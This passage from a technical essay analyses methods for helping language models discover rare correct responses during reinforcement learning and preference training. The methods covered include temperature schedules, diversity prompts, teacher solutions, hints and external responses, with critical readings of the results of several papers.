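with τ_max = 1.2 and a constant d that controls the speed of cooling. In support, they found that alternative continuations that branched off early in a response gave better majority-vote accuracy than ones that branched off late. Average entropy also fell along the response. Their claim that information theory implies such a fall is too strong, since a response can open with a stock phrase and reach its first real choice later.

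In training runs on three small models, this schedule gave a higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The advantage shrank when every method drew 16 responses per prompt, so extra samples provided part of the same benefit. The schedule is also cooler than its description suggests. With the initial d = 25, the formula gives a temperature below 1 from the fifth token and reaches the smaller models' floor of 0.1 at the 19th. Because d grows by 5 with every training step, the opening stretch above 1 lengthens to nearly 190 tokens by step 200. Early in training, much of the benefit may come from making the rest of the response more reliable, as in the last row of the 100-token example.

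A schedule that sets the temperature by position can't single out a decisive token in the middle of a response. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, instead raise the temperature wherever the entropy is high compared with recent tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 23.5%, compared with 18.0% for training at a fixed temperature of 1. But on AIME 2025, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, was 40.5%, compared with 51.7% for the fixed-temperature run and 44.4% for the starting model. The test has only 30 problems, so the drop from the starting model is about one problem.

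Entropy may also be a poor way to locate a rare good token, because it measures only how spread out the model's probabilities are. A choice between a token with 99% probability and one with 1% has an entropy of 0.06, lower than the 0.10 of a routine position in the 100-token example. A rule based on entropy could therefore raise the temperature at the routine positions and lower it at the three choices that y* depends on.

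The temperature can be learned too. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small network that uses the model's internal state at each token to determine whether to change the temperature, and to what. Trained on the same reward as the model, the network learned to use high temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and low ones for calculations and final answers. With Qwen3-4B, average pass@8 on three mathematics benchmarks was 73.5%, against 68.4% at a fixed temperature of 1 and 68.8% with the cooling schedule. Most of the gain over the fixed temperature comes from solving two more problems out of 30 on one benchmark and three more out of 40 on another.

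In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) select token positions during the training update. They sample one group of responses to each prompt at low temperature and another at high temperature, then use the difference in average reward to judge whether the higher temperature helped on that prompt. They train the model only on the high-temperature responses, giving most weight to the tokens whose probabilities depend most on temperature. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, pass@16 reached 62.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five other training methods and 40.9% for the starting model. The gain is larger, and the test is harder to pass by luck, but 16 attempts are too few to tell whether a solution is new or one that the starting model wrote once in a hundred attempts.

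Sampling at a different temperature also creates a mismatch, because policy-gradient training assumes that the responses come from the policy itself. Developers can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. If the sampler makes a rare response 1,000 times as likely, that response gets a weight of 1/1,000. With exact weights, the average update is the same as with ordinary sampling, but training is steadier because it makes frequent small updates towards the rare response instead of an occasional large one. Yang and colleagues found that their schedule improved pass@16 on both of their smallest models without this kind of correction, but on only one with it. The correction mattered more for keeping the worst of 16 responses from getting worse.

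### Asking for a different answer

Temperature reshapes π(y | x), while a changed prompt x′ makes the network compute new scores, which give a different conditional distribution, π(y | x′). The probability of a decisive token can rise from 0.1% to 50% under x′ without making the routine tokens less reliable. A prompt that described the solution would do this most directly, but whoever wrote it would be supplying the discovery. Prompts that ask only for variety are a better test of what a model can reach by itself.

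*SimpleStrat* opens with a model that picks rock 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock, paper, scissors. If paper and scissors split the remaining 1% equally, raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of paper from 0.5% to about 6%. Showing the model that it has already said "rock" and asking for another answer increases it to 50%, if the model complies and paper and scissors remain equally likely.

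The gain is so large because "rock" held nearly all the probability, a condition that exploration bonuses also require. Ruling out 20 particular essays would barely raise the probability of y*, but ruling out their ideas could raise it a great deal, because that removes every essay built on those ideas. So the benefit depends on whether the model responds to a request for "another answer" with a new idea or only a new wording.

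The distinction also applies to temperature. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, warn that a model can produce many variations of a solution that all follow one high-level strategy. For this reason, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, measure quality and separate variety in wording from variety in the flow of a computation. They compare independent samples with lists written in one pass and with answers written one at a time, where the model can see its earlier answers.

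The best-known list prompt is Verbalized Sampling, from the paper of the same name by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025). The paper traces much of the sameness of trained models to annotators who systematically prefer familiar text. The prompt asks for several responses and a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A program then picks one response according to the stated probabilities. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they need not match its actual probability of producing each joke.

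The figures may add little to the list itself. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many valid answers and measured coverage, the share of those answers that a model gave. The table shows coverage after 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Study's own list prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| List prompt in the Verbalized Sampling format | 83.0% | 76.3% |
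| Same, with probabilities (the original method) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped in three comparisons and hurt in the fourth, and the format of the prompt usually made a bigger difference. Coverage reflects variety in meaning more than variety in wording, because rephrasing a valid answer doesn't increase it. But it counts all valid answers equally, so it can't show whether the later ones are better. These questions also have a limited number of known answers, which is when ruling out earlier answers works best. *SimpleStrat*, which divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each, reports up to five times the coverage on similar questions.

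Results on longer or more open tasks are less encouraging. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* finds that simple changes to sampling or prompts did not restore enough variety in book reviews and code. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods built to diversify a small set of answers soon start to produce repeats. The gains also depend on how the candidates are used. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* finds that meaningful variations in the input can help, though how much depends on the task, and that the benefit may vanish under majority voting. A rare correct answer loses a majority vote, but a judge who compares responses can still pick it out.

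DORA, a method Gurjar and colleagues developed for text games, combines a list prompt with a program that filters out repeated actions. At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it explores, it lists 20 possible actions, and the program deletes any already tried in the same situation. The program then scores the rest by the model's own token probabilities, favouring actions whose words are all fairly likely, and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring actions a greater chance.

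The experiments measured game scores and the number of different situations reached, so rewording an old action didn't improve the results. In TextWorld, DORA raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 40.7% with a plain prompt to 50.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 29.2% to 45.4%. Llama also reached more than twice as many situations with DORA as with any other prompt. Simply telling the models to explore raised Llama's score slightly and lowered Qwen's. On Jericho, a set of long and difficult adventure games written by people, DORA didn't help Llama, which scored about 2% with or without it.

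Even in the easier games, Llama did worse than with the plain prompt when the program picked evenly from the same lists, so variety alone was not enough. DORA thus benefits from trying plausible actions that the model had neglected, and its scoring disfavors very improbable ones. A game also has few sensible actions in any situation, so 20 suggestions may include most of them, whereas 20 proofs or essays cover far less of what is possible.

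Some developers train the model to respond to requests for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses mode tokens, markers that each elicit a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains a similar control before reinforcement learning and finds that it preserves variety in mathematics and programming, where ordinary fine-tuning caused variety to collapse. Such a control makes it easier to sample several kinds of answer, but the model still has to learn how to produce each kind.

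Preference learning can easily use candidates from a changed prompt. A judge can compare them as responses to the original prompt x. DPO can then train on the comparisons without weighting them, because its loss needs only the probability of each response given x. If a list prompt produces y* once in 1,000 attempts, the learner needs about 1,000 attempts to get its first comparison involving y*, instead of a million. The KL penalty still uses the starting model's probability given x, so the best policy is unchanged. Finding y* early therefore helps only if β is small enough for that policy to write y* often.

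## Adding responses from other models and people

Another model or a person may be able to write y* even though the starting model almost never does. If a stronger model writes y* once in 100 attempts, the learner needs about 100 of its responses to get y*, instead of about a million from the starting model. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it covers only learners that sample from the starting model. But the policy still has to learn to write y* itself, and a good comparison result doesn't guarantee that it will.

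### The cap on external responses

If developers collect thousands of comparisons between y* and ordinary responses, the reward model estimates the reward of y* more precisely, but the reward itself stays at 1. The KL penalty's cap of exp(R_max/β) therefore still applies, and at β = 0.1 the best policy produces y* 2.2% of the time.

Developers can lower β, but this also gives the reward model's mistakes more influence. Overrating a response by 0.2 multiplies its odds by 7 at β = 0.1 and by 55 at β = 0.05. Developers can instead fine-tune the starting model on external responses and measure the KL penalty from the fine-tuned model. The penalty then excludes the change made by fine-tuning, and even a small change of this kind makes a large difference.

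| Probability of y* under the new starting model | Probability under the best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

*P²-DPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that DPO can't learn from a response the starting model would never generate, because the training signal vanishes. This is true only if the response's probability is exactly zero. The policy and the starting model are identical at the start of training, so π(y)/π_ref(y) is 1 for both a one-in-a-million response and a common one. The signal starts at half its maximum strength and fades only as the policy comes to favour the winning response.

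In practice, DPO can even exceed the cap. If y* appears in a single comparison and wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, because the data include none of the 27% of such comparisons that y* would lose. But a response that is worse by one unit of reward also wins 27% of the time, and after a single win DPO would promote it just as strongly.

### Teacher solutions for problems a model can't solve

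*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June 2026, uses very few external responses to change the starting model. Its method repeats a three-step cycle three times. First, the model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, in three separate runs, to measure how many attempts it needs for a first success. An unnamed teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that took more than 32 attempts or remained unsolved, and the model learns to imitate them. Finally, GRPO trains the model on its own responses to a wider range of problems, chosen so that it can solve enough of them to learn from.

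The table shows pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

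The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while GRPO alone lowered it by half a point. Across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems became solvable. The paper's totals imply that only 38 went from solved to unsolved, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they tested. These counts don't fully agree with the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems before training, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53. The scores alone still imply a net gain of roughly 170 problems.

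It is much less clear how much of this gain came from the teacher. The study's only trained comparison is GRPO alone, and the curriculum differs from it in both the choice of problems and the use of the teacher's solutions. The study has no run that keeps the three cycles without the teacher, and none that stops after imitation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that choosing harder problems can raise pass@256 without outside help.

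Qwen3-8B gained 17 points with the curriculum and 14 with GRPO alone, but GRPO alone did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests. GRPO alone lowered Llama's score, and avoiding that loss accounted for two-thirds of the curriculum's 22-point lead over it.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve 77 training problems that it had failed before. The teacher had written solutions to at most 60 of the unsolved problems, so the model became able to solve at least 17 without seeing a worked solution to them. Qwen2.5-7B newly solved 21 problems, and the teacher had written 40 solutions to problems that model had failed. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding numbers were 44 and 60. These two models could have learned all their new solutions by imitation, although their better test scores show that they also learned something more general.

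The scores before training also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen3 model up to 32,000 tokens per response, and it solved 77% of the same problems in 16 attempts. They warn that a short length limit makes easy problems look hard because the model runs out of room, and that training readily fixes this by teaching the model to write more compactly. If the curriculum study used a short limit, the model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems before training, given more tokens.

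Each model saw between 60 and 103 teacher solutions, too few to teach it much mathematics. But the prompt asked the teacher to check its work halfway through, try a second approach and always state a final answer. A model could plausibly learn these habits from a few dozen examples, and GRPO could then reinforce them on many other problems. If so, the teacher's habits made some rare solutions more common, and most of the learning happened later, during GRPO.

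### Mixing in a stronger model's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparisons that the curriculum study lacks, although it measures average accuracy instead of pass@256. Its method, LUFFY, puts one solution by DeepSeek-R1 into each GRPO group alongside seven of the model's own. If all seven fail, R1's solution gets a signal of 7/8 and the others get −1/8. If all seven succeed, every solution gets zero. The model therefore imitates R1 mainly on problems it can't yet solve. LUFFY has no KL penalty, so the cap doesn't apply.

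The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks and three tests of other knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on own responses | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Imitating R1 | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Imitating R1, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

Imitation or reinforcement learning alone produces most of the improvement in mathematics, and combining them adds a few points. So a gain after both stages can't be credited to either one without runs that test each separately. Imitation also lowered the model's scores in other subjects by about ten points, and later reinforcement learning didn't reverse the drop.

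Another experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the model found new solutions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a harder set of problems, and its rewards fell to zero when it learned only from its own responses. Its rewards rose steadily when the groups included R1's solutions, which supplied the successes that the model wasn't producing.

Even then, a model can learn little from the parts of a solution that are newest to it. In the basic version of LUFFY, the signal for a token with probability π in R1's solution is proportional to π(1 − π), so a 1% token gets about a twenty-fifth of the signal for a 50% token. Training mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced π with π/(π + 0.1) in the objective, which makes the signal for a 1% token about eight times as strong. The increase is at most tenfold, so a one-in-10,000 token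 still gets very little. In ordinary imitation, the signal is proportional to 1 − π, so it is strongest for the least likely tokens.

### Giving away the opening

Qu and colleagues use human-written solutions as hints. They show the model the opening of a solution, ask it to continue, and train only on the text it generates. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening that leads to at least one success, then train on equal numbers of prompts with and without the hint.

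A hint changes the search in the same way as feedback on partial responses. Suppose y* requires three choices, each with a probability of 1%. If the hint contains the first two, the model completes y* in 1% of attempts, and about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Training can then make the third choice reliable. Without the hint, the model still has to make the first two choices, so the probability of y* rises only from one in a million to one in 10,000.

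Qu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the model's habit of going back over earlier steps. When it restates the hint in its own words, it practises those steps too. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating anything from the hint. As their explanation predicts, it solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it.

They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 problems that it had failed in 128 attempts each, also without a KL penalty.

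| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating hints plus the model's own successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% |

The hints clearly helped, but most of the improvement happened without them. The problems were easier than their selection suggests. When tested again, the model solved them 0.6% of the time, and at that rate it has a 48% chance of failing all 128 attempts at a problem. Plain reinforcement learning could find those rare successes and learn from them. The hints mattered more when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. Pass@1 on the hard problems was then 14.0% with hints and 2.2% without, probably because the easy problems dominated the updates when there were no hints.

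Imitating full human solutions did far worse than plain reinforcement learning here, whereas imitating R1 worked well for Yan and colleagues. Both sets of solutions were correct, but R1 writes out its reasoning at length, as the trained models do, while human solutions are usually terse and skip steps. A model that copies the human style loses the checking and backtracking that its own successes depend on. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY on the human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

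### The policy's own responses or other models'

Preference training has long used responses from a mixture of models. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with about 60,000 prompts, has responses to each prompt from four models sampled from a pool of 17. Such a pool can easily produce responses that the policy would rarely write. If external responses were valuable mainly for their coverage, training on them should work better than training on the policy's own responses, at least when those are poor.

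In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. One reward model judged all the responses, whatever their source. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Responses used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, external | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
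| One round, own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds, both external | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| External, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama improved more when trained on its own responses, and two rounds of this raised its win rate to 44.5%. Zephyr, which started with a much lower win rate, improved more from external responses at first and from its own afterwards. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in training and high-quality ones later. This fits the argument for changing the starting model, because one round on external responses made Zephyr's own samples much more useful. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, got worse in two of the three cases where it trained on its own responses, which is consistent with the same account, but external responses barely helped it either.

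Which source of responses works better also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses with training it on the same number of external pairs. Its own responses gave better results in mathematics and coding, by six and seven points, while external ones were better for creative writing and recommendations, by about three points. Each category covers only part of AlpacaEval 2, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Mixing the two sources in equal parts worked best overall. A Tulu 3 model trained on the mixture reached a win rate of 20.6%, compared with 15.2% when trained on its own responses and 14.2% when trained on external ones.

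The mixture's advantage may come partly from how Li and Khashabi sampled the policy. They used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, which removes many unlikely tokens. With less restrictive sampling, the policy itself might have produced some of the variety found in the external responses.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for a model's own responses. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on responses by aya-3B, far less than it gained from its own. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality. But aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from a stronger model.

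Like the pool-selection experiments, these three comparisons didn't test whether the policy learned to write responses that it couldn't in practice have produced before. They do show that adding external responses doesn't automatically help, even when those responses increase coverage.

### Telling the sources apart

External responses can harm training when the preferred response always comes from one source and the rejected one from another, because DPO can reduce its loss by learning any difference between the two groups. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the policy wrote every rejected one, training can reduce the loss by making the policy sound like GPT-4o, even if the policy doesn't learn the qualities the judges were meant to reward.

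In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in safety training. They trained six models of seven or eight billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, then measured how often the models gave fully harmful answers to harmful requests. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 54% |
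| Best-scored from 11 models | Worst-scored from 11 models | 22% |
| Best-scored of the policy's own | Worst-scored of the policy's own | 14% |

When GPT-4o supplied the winners, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate winners from losers with hardly any overlap. Wang and colleagues infer that the policies learned superficial differences instead of safe behaviour. They tried removing the obvious differences in a similar setup, which paired responses preferred by people with the policy's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before these changes, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they cleaned up formatting and 53% after they matched relevance. If the policy was relying on style, it was relying on subtler features than these.

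The first row of the table also has a simpler problem, which is that nobody judged its pairs. The researchers assumed that GPT-4o's response was better, so a pair could contain two safe responses, or a refusal on the losing side, and teach nothing useful about safety. The second row is a fairer test of external responses, because a reward model chose the winner and the loser, and either could come from any of the 11 models. Most of the harm disappeared in this test. The remaining gap of eight points suggests that the policy's own responses still have some advantage, perhaps because two responses from one model differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

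The source of the responses made almost no difference to scores on general tests. But these were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, where preference training rarely changes scores much.

The shortcut of relying on style is a serious concern for a rare response like y*. An external y* will usually differ from the policy's samples in many ways besides the decisive one, and a single comparison can't show which difference mattered. Developers can make the decisive difference clearer by comparing y* with other responses from the same source, so that style doesn't predict the winner.

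### Borrowing a judge instead of a writer

Other models can also help by scoring responses. Huang and colleagues assume that developers have several existing reward models of unknown quality, perhaps trained for another language or a related task. Substituting each model's rewards for the true ones in the formula for π* gives a policy. Their algorithm estimates how well these policies do on the true objective and collects new human comparisons on responses from the best of them. The practical version, which they tested on summarisation, chooses among these policies by their win rate against the current policy.

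This is sensible because, under a KL penalty, a policy with a nearly optimal score must also cover π* reasonably well. Huang and colleagues prove that the averaged coverage coefficient is at most about

1 + exp(2 · R_max/β) · (shortfall/β)

The bound is very loose, though. For the starting model and y* at β = 0.1, it gives about ten million, while the actual value is about 465.

Suppose an existing reward model gives y* a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. At β = 0.05, the corresponding policy produces y* 90% of the time, so human judges would see it right away. But the reward model can only score responses, not generate them. Unless developers already have a policy trained on those rewards, they must still find y* by sampling from the starting model, which takes about a million draws. The reward model can score those responses in place of human judges, which saves human labels, but it doesn't reduce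 the number of draws or lift the cap.

### Responses that the teacher misses too

A teacher is also a language model, so it too produces some responses only rarely. Yan and colleagues began with 94,000 problems and kept 45,000, discarding those where R1's solution was wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. Even their harder training set contains only problems that R1 solved within 4,000 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn from a teacher on problems the teacher can solve, but it leaves out problems where the teacher might not have helped.

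Adding a second model helps most if the two models miss different responses. Suppose that for 10% of prompts, each model practically never writes the best response. Both miss it on only 1% of prompts if their gaps are independent, but on 10% if their gaps coincide, in which case the second model adds nothing. For models that learned from similar text, the overlap is probably between these extremes, and it should be larger when one model has already learned from the other. The starting model for ProRL, for example, had been trained to imitate R1, so R1 would be a poor teacher for finding what that model misses.

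The studies of LUFFY, POPE and the curriculum don't measure this overlap. Researchers could measure it by drawing thousands of responses from both models on the same problems and counting the problems that each model solves and the other doesn't. The counts would show, before any training, how much a teacher could add.

Human solutions avoid some of these shared gaps, which is an advantage of the hints that Qu and colleagues use. But a hint works only if the model can finish the solution. Qu and colleagues expect that hints won't be enough for problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and that developers would then have to train on the external text itself. That training was unstable when Qu and colleagues tried it.
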